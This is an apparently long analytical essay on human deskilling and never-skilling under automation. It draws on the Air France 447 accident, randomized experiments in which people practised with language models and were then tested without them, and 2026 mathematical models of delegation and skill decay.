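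Ross and colleagues propose a training method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The program first learns from an expert's runs. It then does the task itself, and the expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reached. The program learns from all the examples so far, and the process repeats. The method did better than earlier ones at teaching programs to steer in a 3D racing game and to play Super Mario Bros.

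The theory behind it limits the extra cost to uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. With u = 5, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 0.5 instead of 10. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the limit is no better than before. The learner may also find its own situations harder than the expert's. If it gets 2% of them wrong, the limit with u = 5 is back at 10.

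The comparison with a person holds best when the assistant keeps correcting him, because he then practices mostly in situations the assistant allows, much as the program trains on situations the expert visits. Once he works alone, his own small errors lead to situations he has rarely encountered. The comparison doesn't hold for a radiologist reading separate scans, because an error on one scan doesn't make the next one less familiar.

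The theory's worst case also leaves out ways a person may do better than it predicts. Someone who has never skidded on a particular bend may still know to ease off the accelerator, and he can often slow down, ask for help or learn from the first few seconds. But the theory also treats the error rate, ε, as fixed, whereas a frightened or overloaded person may become more error-prone with each step. The formulas therefore can't predict how often a person will fail. They do suggest that an evaluator should let a simulator run continue after the person's first mistake, because a run that stops there can't show whether he would have recovered.

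### Air France Flight 447

Ice on the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 caused a temporary fault. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, but the aircraft was still flying level when the autopilot disconnected. According to the BEA, the procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the automatic systems and set the nose angle and engine power to known values that would keep the aircraft level. All the speed readings would have become valid again within 61 seconds if the aircraft had stayed in normal flight.

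The captain had left for his rest about eight minutes earlier. The copilot at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, while his colleague had 6,547. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled about 8 degrees to the right within two seconds. The copilot at the controls moved the sidestick almost from stop to stop to level the wings, and pulled the nose up at the same time. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

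The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was descending at around 10,000 feet per minute, and its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was over 40 degrees. Everyone on board died, and the BEA thought that from about the time the captain returned, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered.

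Both copilots had practised for unreliable airspeed and for stalls, but in quite different conditions.

| | What the copilots had practised | What they met on Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable airspeed | A known simulator exercise at low altitude, in which the readings disagreed without any warning messages | A surprise at 35,000 feet, at night, with many messages and alarms |
| Stall | Basic training and one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, with the warning expected and the response prepared | An unexpected warning above 37,000 feet, in the middle of another problem |
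| Flying by hand | No training at high altitude | High-altitude flight in turbulence, with the controls responding differently in roll |

Recent flying had done little to fill these gaps. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, and pilots did essentially no hand-flying during cruise.

The clearest of the three kinds of distributional shift here is that the assistant kept the easy cases. The autopilot flew at high altitude when the readings were good and returned control to the crew when they weren't. The crew also lost corrections they were used to. The stall protection and the limits on raising the nose and banking disappeared, and sideways movements of the stick began to move the control surfaces directly. The BEA suggests that the pilot flying may not have fully understood the change, and may have shared a common belief that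 the aircraft could not stall.

The accident is a weaker example of a handover in the middle of a situation the crew would not have entered, because the autopilot left them an aircraft in level flight and a crew flying by hand could have met the same ice. The crew's own actions then produced most of the danger. The first pull on the stick made the aircraft climb, the climb slowed it, and the loss of speed led to a stall, so each stage took them further from anything they had practised. Ross and colleagues describe this kind of compounding. Another wrong action also became more dangerous as the aircraft slowed, because recovery needed a stronger correction with every second.

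Once the aircraft had stalled, the stall warning became misleading. The computers discarded the angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning. Pushing the nose down was correct, but it could make the readings valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded to the warning by pulling the nose up, after which it stopped. Pilots do not learn in training that a stall warning may stop because the stall has got worse.

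The pilots' knowledge may have misled them too. The pilot flying reduced power and said, "I have the impression we have speed," apparently fearing the aircraft was going too fast. In their theoretical training, pilots learned to link buffet, the shaking that comes before a stall, with flying too fast as well as too slowly, but on the A330 only an approaching stall causes it. The BEA also thinks the pilot flying may have remembered a nose angle of 12.5 degrees from the stall procedure for take-off and used it at a height where it could not work.

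Cockpit design and crew organisation added to the difficulty. An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning. The guidance bars on the displays vanished and came back several times, and at one stage they showed a command to climb. Neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick. The captain had left the less experienced copilot in charge without saying so clearly to both, or giving instructions for the storm zone ahead.

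The BEA studied reports and statements from seventeen similar events and found that other crews had some of the same problems. They had rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with their situation. Another crew might therefore have failed in the same way at first. But some crews in those events dealt with the nose angle and engine power first, and the known events had not involved large departures from the flight path. Lack of suitable practice probably explains the missed procedure and the distrust of the warning better than it explains why this pilot kept pulling the nose up. The BEA gave only possible explanations for that, including stress, attention fixed on the roll, and his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud.

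Bainbridge pointed out that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill in the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. A procedure existed for the fault on Flight 447, but to use it the pilots had to connect the fault with a training exercise that had looked quite different. Before the accident, airlines, manufacturers and regulators had treated the procedure as a safeguard against blocked probes without noticing how rarely crews used it. Air France had begun replacing the probes, and modified its first aircraft two days before the crash.

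## Testing people after a language model is taken away

Language models now do much of the work in some jobs, and programming is probably the clearest case. Singh and colleagues cite figures from Google's chief executive that AI generated about three-quarters of the company's new code in 2026, up from about half in late 2025, with engineers approving it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

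Both companies sell AI and calculate these figures themselves. The share of code a model writes also doesn't measure how much of an engineer's job it does, because engineers still approve the code and are responsible for it. They also have to do the work themselves when the model's code is wrong or insecure, when a request is unlike anything the model has seen, or when the model is unavailable. To test whether people can do this, several experiments have let them practise with a language model and then taken it away.

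### What this kind of test can show

Researchers assign people at random to practise a task with an assistant or without one. They then remove the assistant and give everyone the same test. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their test scores should come from how they practised.

Comparing the same people's scores with and without an assistant gives much weaker evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis in which students scored far higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams where they couldn't. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the analysis could not show that AI caused the gap.

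Even a well-run experiment of this kind can show only that people learned less with the assistant or tried less hard without it. If they started as beginners, it can't show that they lost a skill. Suppose two groups would both score 20% on a quiz before practising, and afterwards one scores 67% and the other 50%. The second group learned less, but it still scores much higher than it would have before practising. To detect deskilling, researchers need to measure skilled people before the assistant arrives and again after they have relied on it, as the colonoscopy studies did.

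These experiments come closer to testing for never-skilling, but a low score after an hour's practice shows at most the start of it. The person might catch up after a week of working without the model. To establish never-skilling, researchers would have to test people again later and find that the gap had lasted.

The test also resembles an outage more than a silent failure, because participants know the assistant is gone. It measures how well people do the task alone, and gives only indirect evidence of whether they would notice a mistake in the assistant's work.

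### Engineers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used the programming language Python at least once a week for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for, say, a network reply. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant that could see their code and produce the correct solution on request. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

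The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01), and the largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. They saved little time partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Anthropic, where the experiment took place, suggests that the engineers without AI learned to find errors by making more of them. Many of their errors involved the Trio concepts the quiz covered, and they had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong.

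The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Minutes on the task | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
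| Had it do everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, did about as well as the engineers without AI, while those who had the AI write the code or fix the errors did far worse. The slowest group also had the lowest scores, so relying on AI didn't reliably save time. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. An engineer who is curious about how a library works may ask more questions and also learn more from any method. The table therefore can't show that telling someone who delegates to ask questions would raise their score from 39% to 86%.

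The main result is more reliable because the engineers were randomly assigned to groups, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain. With 26 people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The engineers also took the quiz right after the task, so it doesn't measure what they would have known after a month of working with Trio.

### Pupils with two kinds of chatbot

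*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, run in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 maths classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and they then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both practice and exam scores counted towards pupils' grades.

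The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook. Others had an open chatbot built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, that would answer whatever they asked. The rest had a guided tutor built on the same model. Its hidden instructions included the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes pupils commonly made, and a requirement to give hints without revealing the answer.

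| | Notes and textbook | Open chatbot | Guided tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% (+48%) | 65% (+127%) |
| Exam score | 32% | 27% (−17%) | 32% (no clear change) |

The percentages in brackets are relative changes, so the open chatbot's 17% loss is a fall of 5.4 marks out of 100. The 95% confidence interval for that loss runs from about 3% to 30%. For the guided tutor, the interval runs from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%, so the experiment found no harm but can't rule out a modest one. Pupils with the tutor more than doubled their practice scores but made no measurable gain in the exam, so practice scores alone would not have shown a school which pupils could do the maths.

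When the researchers asked the open chatbot to solve each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had taught pupils bad methods, pupils should have lost the most marks on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of this for errors of logic and a weak sign for arithmetic errors (p ≈ 0.08). They conclude that the main problem was pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipping the thinking. This seems likely, although the data don't rule out that wrong answers did some of the damage.

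Unlike the open chatbot, the guided tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from pupils, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Taking away the laptops before the exam is unlikely to explain the open-chatbot group's loss in performance, since pupils with the guided tutor also had to give up their laptops.

Pupils did not notice the difference. Those with the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it. This is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether AI has affected their skills.

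Help from a language model doesn't always reduce learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 participants. People who received maths hints written by ChatGPT showed learning gains of 17%, against 1.85% for people with no help. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but the difference could have been chance. This result may look so much better than the Turkish one partly because the comparison group had no help, whereas the Turkish pupils without AI had textbooks, notes and a lesson just beforehand.

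### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments in which people could skip any problem. Participants came from an online research platform and practised for only 10 to 15 minutes. The assistant was GPT-5. In the fraction experiments, it had the solution to each problem in advance, so anyone who typed "answer?" immediately got a correct one. This avoided the bad answers that complicated the Turkish experiment.

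In the first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems. One group had AI for 12 problems and then lost it without warning for the last three. On those three, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who worked without AI throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

This result is weaker than it looks because the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, and people with AI could meet the practice requirement by copying answers. If everyone excluded would have scored zero on the final problems, the gap would disappear, with both groups averaging about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but people who couldn't solve three easy problems probably wouldn't have done well on the last three.

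The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared and using those scores for exclusions. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the AI did, so that the screen changed for both groups. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77% (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment tested reading comprehension instead, with 201 people. The AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

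In each experiment, extra skipping by people who had been given AI can account for at most about half of the gap in solving. The rest came from problems they attempted and got wrong. Lower persistence therefore probably explains some of the drop in scores, but not all of it.

The second experiment also asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Group | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
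| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

As in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked for answers did worst, but this comparison is misleading. Neither group in the last two rows used AI, yet the people who turned it down solved 89% and the control group solved 77%. The most likely reason is that people who decline an easy answer are more able or more determined than average, even though the groups had scored about the same on the easy fractions at the start. People who ask for answers may be less able or less determined than average. If AI had no effect on those who ignored it, the six-point gap between the randomised groups implies a loss of about seven points for those who used it, which is smaller than the 12-point gap between answer-seekers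 and the control group.

People who used AI for answers also fell 11 points below their own scores on the easy fractions, while the control group's scores barely changed. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing people getting worse at something they could already do. But people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so a loss of effort or confidence is a better explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't learn what they can do. The experiments don't test either idea.

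Participants had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on correct answers and they could skip problems without penalty. An engineer whose system is down can't skip the problem, so he may give up less often than they did. Losing an assistant that answers everything is also more annoying than losing a sidebar of old solutions. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and don't know whether the effect would last for hours or build up over months.

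### How large the losses are

Two of these papers report a loss of "17%", but the figures are calculated differently. The engineers' quiz scores were 17 points lower, a relative fall of about a quarter. The pupils' exam scores were 5.4 points lower, a relative fall of 17%. Dividing each difference by the spread of scores makes the two results easier to compare.

| Who practised with AI | Score without AI practice | Score after AI practice | Loss in standard deviations |
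|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, new library | 67% | 50% | 0.74 |
| Pupils, open chatbot | 32% | 27% | 0.19 |
| Pupils, guided tutor | 32% | 32% | 0.01 |
| Adults, fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 0.45 |
| Adults, fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 0.20 |
| Adults, reading | 89% | 76% | 0.42 |

The two largest experiments with unrestricted AI both found losses of about 0.2, and the smallest experiment found the largest loss. AI may really do more harm when people are learning an unfamiliar library than when they are practising maths that a teacher has just explained. But small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it. With 26 people in each group, a true loss of 0.2 would reach statistical significance only about one time in ten, and only when chance had made it look much bigger. I expect that repeating the engineers' experiment with several hundred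 people would show a smaller loss, though probably still a loss.

There is much less evidence of never-skilling outside experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compared how different cohorts practised an elite skill. Newer users practised in a style that resembles working with AI, and the difference did not come from established users changing their habits. One might expect this pattern if never-skilling were beginning, since never-skilling affects newcomers and not people who already have the skill. But the paper states that its tests don't show that AI caused the change in style.

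### Customer-support workers during outages

In an article reprinted by Scientific American, Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says people who work with AI are "basically borrowing skills" from it. The best evidence that workers can sometimes keep these skills comes from a company whose AI occasionally broke down.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large US software company. From late 2020, the company gave some of them an assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The assistant was trained on past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents. It raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by about 15% on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36%,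 and the most skilled gained nothing.

The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or a few hours. When an outage came one month after agents got the AI, their chats returned to nearly their old length. After three months with the AI, their chats stayed shorter than before they had it, even during outages, which suggests they were not merely borrowing its skill. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed many of the AI's suggestions in their first month, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

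This is encouraging, but the measurements are rough. When the AI was working, chats were 10% to 15% shorter than before, and during outages they were 15% to 25% shorter. Losing the AI is unlikely to have made agents faster, so the chats during outages were probably easier or otherwise different, as the researchers acknowledge. An outage also didn't necessarily affect every agent, so some chats in the "outage" periods may have had AI help. The researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the customer's problem, and a chat may be short because the agent was skilled or because the customer gave up.

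If the agents did keep some skill, several things might explain why they did better than the pupils and the engineers. They never stopped doing the job themselves. On average, they followed only 38% of the suggestions they received, and 30% to 40% of chats got no suggestions even when the system was working. They also had months to learn, and bonuses based partly on their performance made up an estimated 20% to 40% of their pay.

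The suggestions may also have been better teaching material. Sending a reply written in the style of a good agent is practice in writing like one, whereas copying the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show a student how to solve the next. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that feedback made the difference. An agent who sends a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts, while a student who copies a solution may skip the exercise. He rightly calls this a hypothesis, because nobody assigned people to these conditions at random. It would explain why following the AI closely went with more learning in the call centre and less in the experiments with engineers and fractions. However, agents who were keen to improve might also have been more willing to try the suggestions, and would have got faster anyway.

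Researchers can repeat an outage study almost anywhere, because most software fails sometimes. A company that wanted a clearer result could randomize the outages, record whether each problem was solved, and include only workers who were known to have lost access to the assistant.

### Whether reviewing keeps the skill of correcting

Google's engineers approve most of the company's new code without having written it. The high share of AI-written code is less worrying for safety if reviewing alone keeps them able to correct it. Otherwise, their ability to catch the model's mistakes could decline while they do the work the company asks of them.

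Reviewing code takes a somewhat different skill from correcting it, because a reviewer has to recognise that something is wrong, while a person fixing the code has to produce something better. People forget less when they only have to recognise the right answer, so a reviewer might stay fairly good at spotting bad code while getting worse at replacing it, and might not realise this until the AI was unavailable.

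Shen and Tamkin's quiz concentrated on reading code, finding errors and understanding concepts, the skills a reviewer needs. The AI group did worst on finding errors. But the engineers were beginners with the library, and their task was to build features, not review them. The results suggest that somebody who learns with AI may start out as a poor reviewer. They are much weaker evidence about an experienced engineer who reviews AI-written code for a year.

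People may also need to do more than look at finished code to learn from it. Two groups in that experiment had the AI write their code. The two people who then questioned it about the code scored 86%, and the four who didn't scored 39%. In the call centre, agents who ignored most of the AI's suggestions showed no lasting improvement, although they may have read many of them before writing their own. Both comparisons are weak because people sorted themselves into the groups.

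The model of skill by Singh and colleagues also doesn't show whether reviewing work builds skill in the same way as doing it, which an evaluator needs to find out. In their model, a firm chooses how much to engage a worker, and more engagement builds more skill. Engagement can mean deeper review, more hands-on work, or more cases passed to the worker. The model assumes that reviewing and doing build skill in the same way because this simplifies the mathematics.

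Developers are fairly optimistic about AI. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do. About 45% described doing familiar work faster, and 37% described doing work they previously couldn't. They also described learning new skills with AI while supplying the judgement it lacked. Their accounts are good evidence of how their work has changed, but weaker evidence of what they have learned, because the Turkish pupils were also confident about their learning.

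Automation bias can also make a skilled person review badly. Tsipursky describes an experiment in which AI improved the work of 758 knowledge workers on 18 consulting tasks chosen to suit it. On another task, chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, people with AI were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer than people without it. The people with AI hadn't lost any knowledge during the experiment, so a reviewer who starts to catch fewer errors may not have lost any either.

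A direct test would randomly assign experienced engineers to write code by hand, to review AI-written code, or to review it and fix by hand whatever they find wrong. Before the experiment and again after six months or a year, all of them would try to notice and repair planted faults without AI, and the researchers would score the two skills separately. If the engineers who only reviewed code still noticed faults but repaired fewer, they would be missing practice at writing code. If they also noticed fewer faults, reviewing would not be enough to maintain even the skill of noticing them.

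Such a test needs about 390 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 standard deviations, the size found in the two largest experiments. Large software companies have enough engineers, though they would have to keep some of them writing code by hand for months.

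## Predicting how reliance and skill change over time

The experiments with language models followed people for minutes or, in the call centre, for months. Nobody yet has data on longer periods, which someone judging a ten-year arrangement would need. In 2026, several researchers published mathematical models of these longer-term changes. The models show how small losses of skill could build on each other, but they can't predict how large the losses will be or when they will occur.

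### Skill when the delegated share stays fixed

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model one person who does many similar tasks and gives some of them to an AI. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means flawless work. The share of tasks the person delegates is p. Skill changes at the rate

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning, which comes only from the tasks the person still does and shrinks as they approach flawless work. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with the person's current skill. Δ sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end.

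If p never changes, learning and forgetting eventually balance at

θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

With Δ = 2, a person who delegates 10% of the tasks settles at a skill of 0.82, compared with 0.33 at 50% and 0.11 at 80%. For a given share, an expert's skill falls to the same level that a beginner's rises to. This version fits a workplace where a rule sets the share, such as an airline that requires its crews to fly a certain proportion of approaches by hand.

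### When people delegate more because the AI does better

Most users of a language model decide for themselves how much to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi assume that people compare results. The average loss on a task is (1 − θ)² when the person does it and (1 − θₐ)² when the AI does, where θₐ is the AI's skill on the same scale. The delegated share then changes at the rate

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

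People delegate more while the AI does better than they do, and less while it does worse. κ sets how quickly they adjust.

With both equations running, almost everyone eventually either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing or loses all their skill and delegates everything. A balance point, called a saddle, lies between these two states, and almost any small disturbance from it leads to one of them. For an AI skill of 0.5 and Δ = 2, the saddle is at θ = 0.5 and p = 1/3.

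If two people are exactly as good as this AI, but one starts by delegating 30% of the tasks and the other 36%, the first ends with full skill and the second with none. Neither has any reason to change at first. But at 30%, learning outweighs forgetting, so the first person becomes better than the AI, delegates less, and gets still more practice. At 36%, forgetting outweighs learning, so the second person falls behind the AI, delegates more, and practises less.

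An early evaluation can miss eventual deskilling because a person's work and unaided performance can both improve at first. Suppose someone starts at a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% to the same AI, with κ = 3. Their average loss per task is 0.327, compared with 0.36 without the AI. Solving the equations numerically shows that their own skill also rises at first, to about 0.43, before it starts to fall for good. Someone who started at the same skill but delegated 20% would overtake the AI and end up fully skilled.

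Huang and Vishnoi also prove that anyone who starts out worse than the AI will, after some point, do worse with it than they would have without it. This gap shrinks to nothing for people who end up fully skilled, but is permanent for everyone else in this group.

### Why a better AI leads more people to low skill

The AI's skill doesn't appear in the equation for learning and forgetting, so it affects people's skill only through how much they delegate. A better AI outperforms more people, who then start delegating more. People who are still better than the AI have less reason to cut back on delegating. Everyone therefore practises less from then on, which makes the AI look even better by comparison.

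The table shows the tipping point for a person who is exactly as good as the AI, with Δ = 2.

| Skill of the AI and the person | Share delegated above which the person ends with low skill |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

People less skilled than the AI reach the tipping point when they delegate the same or a lower share of their work. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30% would end up fully skilled if they worked with the weakest of these AIs, but not with either of the others.

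Low skill doesn't necessarily mean more harm, though, since a good enough AI can be safe even if nobody corrects its failures.

### What has to be true for there to be two end states

The results depend on the model's assumption that, without AI, everyone eventually becomes flawless, and so better than any imperfect AI. Under this assumption, using the AI always makes performance worse in the end. If practice took people only to 0.9 and the AI's skill were 0.95, even the most practised person would have a reason to delegate, and the high-skill end state would disappear. The low-skill end state exists only if people who have stopped practising do worse than the AI. The two end states therefore exist together only when the AI's skill lies between the skill people keep without practice and the skill they can reach with it.

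If delegating a task also saves effort worth e on the same scale as the losses, even a flawless person will start to delegate when e is greater than (1 − θₐ)², which is only 0.01 for an AI with a skill of 0.9. A small convenience could therefore remove the high-skill state. The recruiters looked harder only when their AI was worse, which suggests that people do weigh effort.

In the basic model, people learn nothing from work they delegate. This seems too pessimistic, given that the call-centre agents who followed the AI's suggestions most closely stayed faster during outages. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two older meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Pupils with a calculator presumably still had arithmetic lessons, so these studies don't show that people can delegate all the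 work and still learn. But they are evidence against any model in which delegating always reduces skill.

Huang and Vishnoi test a version of the model in which people also learn from the AI's output, with strength β. The low-skill end state then rises from 0 to βθₐ/(β + Δ), where θₐ is the AI's skill and Δ is the strength of forgetting. When β equals Δ, this is half the AI's skill. The model still has two end states in this and several other variants, though for many of them the support comes from simulations rather than proof.

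The model also doesn't account for a person's history. It predicts the same future for a surgeon whose skill has fallen to 0.2 and a student who has just reached 0.2, so it doesn't distinguish deskilling from never-skilling. The surgeon would probably relearn faster than the student would learn, which would make recovering from low skill easier than the equations suggest.

### A firm that pays for practice as insurance

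An employer can keep people practising in case the AI fails, even when the AI does better than they do. Singh and colleagues model this decision over two periods. They distinguish an AI's *capability*, how good its output is when it works, from its *reliability*, how often it works. Involving a less capable worker lowers output when the AI works, but when the AI fails, the firm gets only what the worker can do alone.

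The worker's skill holds steady if the firm involves them in a share γ/(γ + φπ) of the workflow, where γ is the speed of forgetting, φ is the speed of learning and π is the chance that the AI fails. With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, values from one of the paper's examples, the share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time.

The firm pays for practice as insurance against future AI failures, so it pays for less when it expects fewer of them. In the last period it pays for none, because there is no future left to protect. More reliable AI therefore increases the practice workers need to keep their skill but reduces the practice the firm is willing to pay for. Greater future capability doesn't affect how much practice the firm pays for, because it doesn't change how often the worker has to step in.

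The firm spends most on its least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level, and stops when they reach that level. The level depends on how much revenue the firm would lose when the AI fails. If a failure mainly harms patients or passengers and the firm doesn't bear the full cost, the firm will presumably set the level too low.

The result changes when workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages. Workers then prefer the job that builds more skill, so a firm may involve them more to attract them. Involvement can then be highest at intermediate reliability, because learning in the model requires both a working AI to learn from and some failures to practise on. The strength of learning is proportional to π(1 − π), which is greatest when the AI fails half the time.

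In the paper's example, involvement peaks when the assistant fails on about half its tasks. No hospital or airline would use an assistant that failed that often. For a system that fails 1% of the time, the learning term is only about a twenty-fifth of its maximum, and in the example any further gain in reliability reduces involvement. The peak also weakens or disappears if people learn only from a working AI or only from its failures. The peak is therefore weak evidence that market competition will keep people practising beside very reliable systems.

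In this model, workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, however little they practise. Singh and colleagues concentrate on workers below that level. The model is therefore a better guide to a junior programmer than to an experienced doctor or pilot, whose skill many safety arrangements rely on.

### Managers with a short horizon

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a decision-maker who chooses how intensively a worker uses AI. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) describes and extends that model. In the model, part of the output gain from AI is the same for every user, and the rest depends on the user's skill. Using AI more erodes that skill, so a large gain today can shrink later.

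An invented example shows why a decision-maker might accept this. Suppose AI adds 15 units to a worker's yearly output, but lost skill reduces that gain by 5 units every year. The gain is 15 units in the first year, 10 in the second, 5 in the third and zero in the fourth, after which it becomes a loss.

| Period counted | Total change in output |
|---|---|
| 3 years | +30 |
| 7 years | 0 |
| 10 years | −75 |

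A manager who expects to change jobs after three years gains 30 units by adopting the AI, while the owner of the firm loses 75 over ten years. An owner who values later years much less than the present may still knowingly accept some loss of skill. If each year counted 30% less than the one before, the ten-year total would be a gain of about 15 units. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for the worse case, in which the person deciding has different incentives from the people who bear the loss.

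The next manager may find the decision hard to reverse, because by then the worker has lost skill and might produce even less without the AI than with it. Removing the AI would then make the first year's figures worse.

Both the model and the example measure ordinary output. If most of the gain from AI doesn't depend on the user's skill, output may hardly fall as skill erodes, and there is no trap in this sense. But the worker could still become unable to take over if the assistant fails, and a manager who watched only output would have even less reason to notice.

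### When a whole profession adopts AI

Colleagues also influence one another. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which each person works either alone or with AI and tends to copy people who are doing better. In the model, skill rises while someone works alone and falls while they use AI. AI-assisted work also loses value as more people use AI, because their output becomes more alike.

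The population has two stable states if the loss of skill encourages AI use more than the loss of originality discourages it. Either few people use AI and average skill is high, or most people use it and average skill is low. With one set of parameters, the population switches to heavy use when the benefit of AI rises to about 0.93, on a scale where unaided work by a fully skilled person is worth 1. It doesn't switch back until the benefit falls to about 0.33. A price rise or a new restriction that returned AI to its earlier usefulness might therefore not restore the earlier level of skill.

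Originality matters much less when reading a scan or flying an approach, where everyone wants the same correct answer, than when writing stories or advertisements. If there is no penalty for being unoriginal, people's own skill is the only thing in this model that limits adoption, and the range in which a profession can become locked in gets wider.

Frigerio and colleagues also find that two populations with the same average skill can be very different. If people switch often between working alone and using AI, their skill levels are similar, and returning to unaided work is harder. If they rarely switch, the population can split into experts who work alone and users who depend on AI.

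The split affects how well a group copes with an outage. Suppose a hospital department has an average skill of 0.5, and its hardest cases need 0.8. If everyone is at 0.5, nobody can take those cases. If half the staff are at 1 and half at 0, the experts can take them, provided the hospital knows who they are and has one on duty. A silent failure is different because the error reaches whoever is using the AI at the time, and in the divided department that is someone with no skill.

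### When the experienced people retire

In all these models, a person can recover lost skill by practising, but none of them includes retirement. A department that keeps its experienced workers fully skilled can still run out of them as they retire if no new workers gain the same experience.

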